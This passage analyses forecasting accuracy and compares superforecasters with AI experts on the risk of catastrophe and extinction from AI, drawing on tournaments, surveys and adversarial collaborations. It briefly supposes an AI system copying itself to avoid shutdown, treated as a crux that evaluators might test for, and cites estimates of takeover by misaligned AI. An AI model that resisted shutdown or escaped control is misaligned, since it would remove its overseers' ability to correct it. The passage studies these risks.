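The Centre also asked whether a Chinese company would release an open model, free for anyone to download, that beat closed Western models on METR's time horizon. METR tests AI systems, and its time horizon measures the length of task a model can complete about half the time, judged by how long the task takes a skilled person. In December 2026 the best open models are Chinese but remain some months behind the leading American ones, so the answer looks likely to be no. The article described the gap as closing faster than analysts had expected but did not say how likely China was to close it within the year.

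Tetlock told the Harvard Kennedy School audience that a phrase like "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from 20% to 80%, so readers can decide after the outcome is known which number the forecaster must have meant. Newport makes the same criticism of officials who say "perhaps" or "could", but it also applies to his own article.

### The Centre's score for 2025

The Centre's reported Brier score for the previous year was 0.115 on 13 questions. That is better than the 0.25 it would have scored by always answering 50%, but 50% is a poor guess for events that rarely happen, and the Centre forecasts many of those. Newport's examples of its successes in 2025 include predicting that India and Pakistan would not fight a significant war, that bird flu would not become a devastating pandemic, and that the oil market would withstand the conflict between Israel and Iran. In each case, predicting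 that nothing dramatic would happen would have been enough. His other example, a rising risk of American involvement in Venezuela, is more impressive because the Centre warned of a change and, he says, did so weeks before the mainstream press noticed.

A fairer comparison is with someone who knows only that most alarming events do not happen and gives each one a 10% chance. If one of the 13 events happened, that person would score 0.07 and beat the Centre comfortably. If two happened, the score would be 0.13 and the Centre would win narrowly. Which of them did better could therefore depend on a single event, or on the formula the Centre used. If it used Brier's original version, which gives scores twice as large, its result would be about 0.06 on the scale used here, slightly better than that person's score even if only one event happened.

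Luck matters a great deal with so few questions. Suppose 13 unrelated events each have a 10% chance of happening, and a forecaster correctly gives each one a 10% chance. Her expected score is 0.09, but her actual score will typically differ from that by about 0.07.

Comparing the figure with scores from other contests would not help much, because some sets of questions are harder than others. Entropic Thoughts' *ACX 2025 Prediction Contest Retrospective* lists one forecaster's Brier scores in nine contests, which range from 0.12 to 0.28. The forecaster placed 17th out of 1,002 with a score of 0.20 in one contest, but 31st out of 842 with a better score of 0.17 in another.

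Even skilled people can find it hard to beat simple rules. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that individual forecasters in its large tournament on existential risk did no better than two basic algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The algorithms did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. To show that its forecasters add something, the Swift Centre would need to publish each question with its date and probability, next to the probability that a simple rule or a public market gave on the same day.

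## Weighing AI experts against superforecasters on the risk of catastrophe

Superforecasters and AI specialists have given very different answers about how dangerous AI is, so an official who wants to know has to decide whose judgment to trust. The official can't wait to see who was right about human extinction, as one could with an election.

Story does not discuss AI timelines or the arguments for AI doom in *Why I generally don't recommend internal prediction markets or forecasting tournaments*, or in the written excerpts from his December 2023 interview with Telling the Future. His view can't be inferred from the Swift Centre's forecasts, which come from a panel, or from what the median superforecaster thinks.

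### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and half specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Only about 30 were AI specialists. The Institute rewarded participants for persuading each other as well as for accuracy. It defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humans within a five-year period, and extinction as a population below 5,000.

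The Institute's 2023 summary, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, gives the median forecasts for all causes combined. Hadshar, writing with the Institute, gives the median forecasts for AI, and the experts in that comparison are the AI specialists.

| Event by 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median expert |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
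| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts' figure for AI extinction is eight times the superforecasters', and for AI catastrophe nearly six times. Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether AI will kill hundreds of millions of people at all. If it does, the medians imply an 18% chance of extinction according to superforecasters and 25% according to the specialists, which is not far apart. (This is only a rough calculation, because the median person on one question may not be the median person on the other.)

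Not everyone worked hard on these estimates. One participant later wrote that he had answered the first round, done a bit of the second and never talked to his teammates. Another remembered someone estimating that fewer than 100 more humans would ever live. A participant who put the chance of extinction from AI at 22% suspected that others had treated a well-known 10% estimate in the background material as the highest respectable answer. A few absurd answers don't change a median much, but it becomes less reliable if many people gave unlikely events little thought.

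### What eight weeks of argument changed

In April and May 2023 the Institute brought together eleven specialists who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, to find out why they disagreed. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The Institute found the specialists through referrals from the wider effective altruism community and from staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project.

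At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The median worried participant gave 25%. Eight weeks later the figures were 0.12% and 20%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, and many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments. Each group could summarise the other's case well. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31, so a lack of effort by the superforecasters does not explain the result either.

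The Institute chose these people because they disagreed, so the gap between their forecasts is much wider than in the tournament. The 20% figure comes from a group picked for being worried, so it doesn't represent AI experts in general.

Despite the gap between their headline figures, the two groups agreed on some points. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work, and the median worried participant gave 88%. The sceptics put the chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low human well-being over the next thousand years at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics not until 2450. The sceptics also thought that killing everyone would remain difficult,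 and that society would respond to the danger better than the worried group expected.

Changing the definition of disaster narrows the gap but does not close it. When the Institute asked about the death of more than 60% of humans within five years, the two groups' medians were 1% and 32%.

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would usually be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said a demonstration would move them. If nobody found such abilities by 2030, the worried group would worry somewhat less. Participants' answers implied that one of the best cruxes would close only about 5% of the gap on average, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7 for a typical pair.

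Part of the reason is that a sceptic's forecast of 0.12% has to equal the average of what she would believe after a "yes" and after a "no", weighted by how likely she thinks each answer is. If she gives the alarming discovery a 10% chance, it can raise her forecast to 1.2% at most, because 10% of 1.2% is already the full 0.12%. Only a discovery she had thought no more than 0.6% likely could raise it to 20%. So no single event that sceptics already consider plausible can move them to the worried group's view.

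### Checking the forecasts that have come due

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in *What did forecasters get right and wrong* that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be luck. A sample of the educated public was 1.82 standard deviations less accurate than the median participant.

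Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. The table shows the probability each group had given to results that AI systems later achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
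| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

An official who had no idea whether AI experts or superforecasters understood AI progress better should now lean towards the experts. If she treats the four results as one piece of evidence and uses the averages, she should be about 72% confident that the experts understood it better. Treating the results as four independent tests would raise that to over 98%, but they were far from independent, since the same improvement in language models lay behind all of them. The lower figure is therefore probably closer to the confidence she should have.

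An earlier contest had a similar result. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes an experiment by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt on forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind, whom the review calls superforecasters, underestimated progress by the widest margin. By the second year, machine-learning researchers were better calibrated, but the superforecasters' predictions were still too low.

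Experts were less accurate than superforecasters about two climate technologies. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts also expected faster progress than superforecasters in AI, and there it made them more accurate. Their better AI forecasts may therefore partly reflect a general optimism about technology.

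None of this shows who is right about extinction. The Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 short-term questions and their forecasts of long-term risk.

### Where the groups stood in 2026

Superforecasters have since changed their minds about the speed of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly asks AI experts, superforecasters and the public the same questions in a survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median AI expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The survey defined it roughly as an AI that can outdo strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work, for at most five times the cost of human labour. Assuming the panel does reach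 that agreement, the experts' median date for it was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

Among people who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, the superforecasters also raised their forecast of AI's impact more than the experts did, by 0.39 points on a ten-point scale compared with 0.20.

The next survey, published as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters put the chance of such an event by 2050 at 70%, slightly higher than the experts' 62%, while the public put it at 35%. Superforecasters and experts both thought that if such an event ever happened, there was a 50% chance it would happen by 2035. Both also saw a 50% chance that American, British or EU authorities would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by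 2030.

We can infer little about the original dispute from agreement about an event of that size. By the tournament's definition, a catastrophe would kill more than 800 million people, over 16 million times as many as the smaller event requires. For the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, the Institute's summary gives medians only for the experts: 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. Some forecasters expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting before anything on that scale could happen.

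Combining those two figures into a single overall forecast would require the probability of rapid progress. In 2025 the panel had estimated what share of its members would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario best matched reality, and the experts' average answer was 23%. After readers of *Introducing LEAP* objected that this figure was not the probability of rapid progress, the Institute reworded its report.

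### Base rates and long arguments

The case for superforecasters rests on their track record and their caution about dramatic stories. The sceptics in the 2023 project started from the view that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group cited a different historical precedent, the extinction of many large mammals when humans reached new continents. Forecasters trained in base rates still have to judge which comparison fits. Superforecasters earned their name on questions that mostly ran for less than a year, where it is usually sensible to start by expecting little change. That habit could mislead them about an unprecedented technology.

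The sceptics also put less trust in arguments with many steps. If a disaster requires five things to happen, each with a 50% chance given the ones before it, the chance of disaster is 3%. But the worried group's summary of its position was that survival "requires many things to go right". If survival requires five things, each with a 90% chance given the ones before it, the chance of disaster is 41%. Doubting long arguments therefore supports the sceptics only if disaster, rather than survival, requires many things to happen, and the two groups disagree partly about that.

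In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's post, one reader suggested that the worried group relies on theory because it is predicting a break with the past, so precedent favors the other side. Another reader thought this was probably right but replied that it doesn't make long arguments more reliable. In this reader's view, an argument that fails to persuade intelligent people with good records is probably too weak to outweigh the fact that elaborate predictions usually fail. The reader added that worried specialists have more reason to be biased, since if they are right, they are among the most important people in history.

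The experts are also a self-selected group. People who think AI is harmless seldom make a career of studying its dangers, so some of the experts' concern probably came before their expertise. But some skilled forecasters are worried too. Thirteen forecasters from Samotsvety, the group whose members advised Upstart, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, barring an earlier catastrophe. This figure is not directly comparable with the tournament's, because a takeover might not kill most people. Forecasters who choose to study AI may also be unusually worried about it.

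### Applying two of Story's ideas

Story's general view is that tournaments reveal more about the forecasters than about the world, though he does not apply it to this dispute himself. He would use a tournament to find people worth consulting, but the 2022 tournament cannot identify them for extinction risk, because accuracy on its short-term questions was not correlated with any particular view of the long-term risk. An official will learn more from the participants' reasons, such as whether they expect governments to act after a smaller disaster, than from their ranking.

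The other idea is that a forecaster can correct a bias that the people around him share, as Story did by adding 10% to his colleagues' forecasts of Russian aggression. Superforecasters in 2022 underestimated AI progress, which might be a reason to raise their 0.38% forecast of extinction, but it is unclear by how much. Adding ten percentage points gives over 10%, well above the AI specialists' 3%, while adding a tenth of the original figure gives only 0.42%.

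The benchmark results don't give a better estimate of extinction risk. Superforecasters gave an average chance of about one in ten to results that then happened, but this doesn't justify multiplying their extinction forecast by ten, to 3.8%. That calculation uses only events that happened, so it gives a multiplier above one for any forecast below 100%. It would also raise the experts' forecast about fourfold, to 12%, leaving a threefold gap between the groups.

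A better way is to split the risk into two parts: the chance that powerful AI arrives by 2100, and the chance that it causes a catastrophe if it does. The sceptics in the 2023 project already gave the first part 90%. Raising that to 100% would only increase their estimate of the overall risk from 0.12% to 0.13%. Nearly all of their disagreement with the worried group is about the second part, which benchmark scores do not measure. This fits the participants' own view that progress in many AI capabilities was not a strong crux for either group.

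Speed could still affect the second part, because faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. The experts in the 2026 survey thought a catastrophe by 2100 was five times as likely with rapid progress as with slow progress. If the sceptics had assumed slow progress and accepted the same multiplier, their forecast would rise to 0.6%, still far below 20%. On the same assumptions, the tournament superforecasters' forecast of an AI catastrophe would rise from 2.13% to about 11%, almost the same as the specialists' 12%.

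Story's rule for Russia stopped working once everyone had learned the lesson, and the same may be true here. By 2026 superforecasters expected artificial general intelligence slightly sooner than experts did. Anyone who now raises superforecasters' risk estimates to correct for slow timelines may be correcting a mistake the superforecasters have already fixed.

### Combining the two forecasts

Someone who cannot choose between the groups might average their estimates, which can be done in more than one way. The ordinary average of 0.12% and 20% is 10%. Forecasters often average the odds instead, by multiplying the two sets of odds and taking the square root, which gives a probability of 1.7%. The ordinary average is right for an official who thinks one group is correct but has no idea which. Averaging the odds makes more sense if each group has part of the evidence. The choice matters much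 less with the tournament's medians for AI extinction, 0.38% and 3%, because the ordinary average is 1.7% and averaging the odds gives 1.1%.

Many decisions do not depend on which group is right. If a catastrophe kills at least 800 million people, the superforecasters' 2.13% risk implies an average of at least 17 million deaths, and the specialists' 12% implies at least 96 million. A safety measure that cut the risk by a tenth would save an average of at least 1.7 million lives by the lower estimate and 9.6 million by the higher, and a government would probably want it in either case. The disagreement matters for measures justified only by the higher estimate, such as stopping AI development for decades and giving up whatever medical advances it would have brought.
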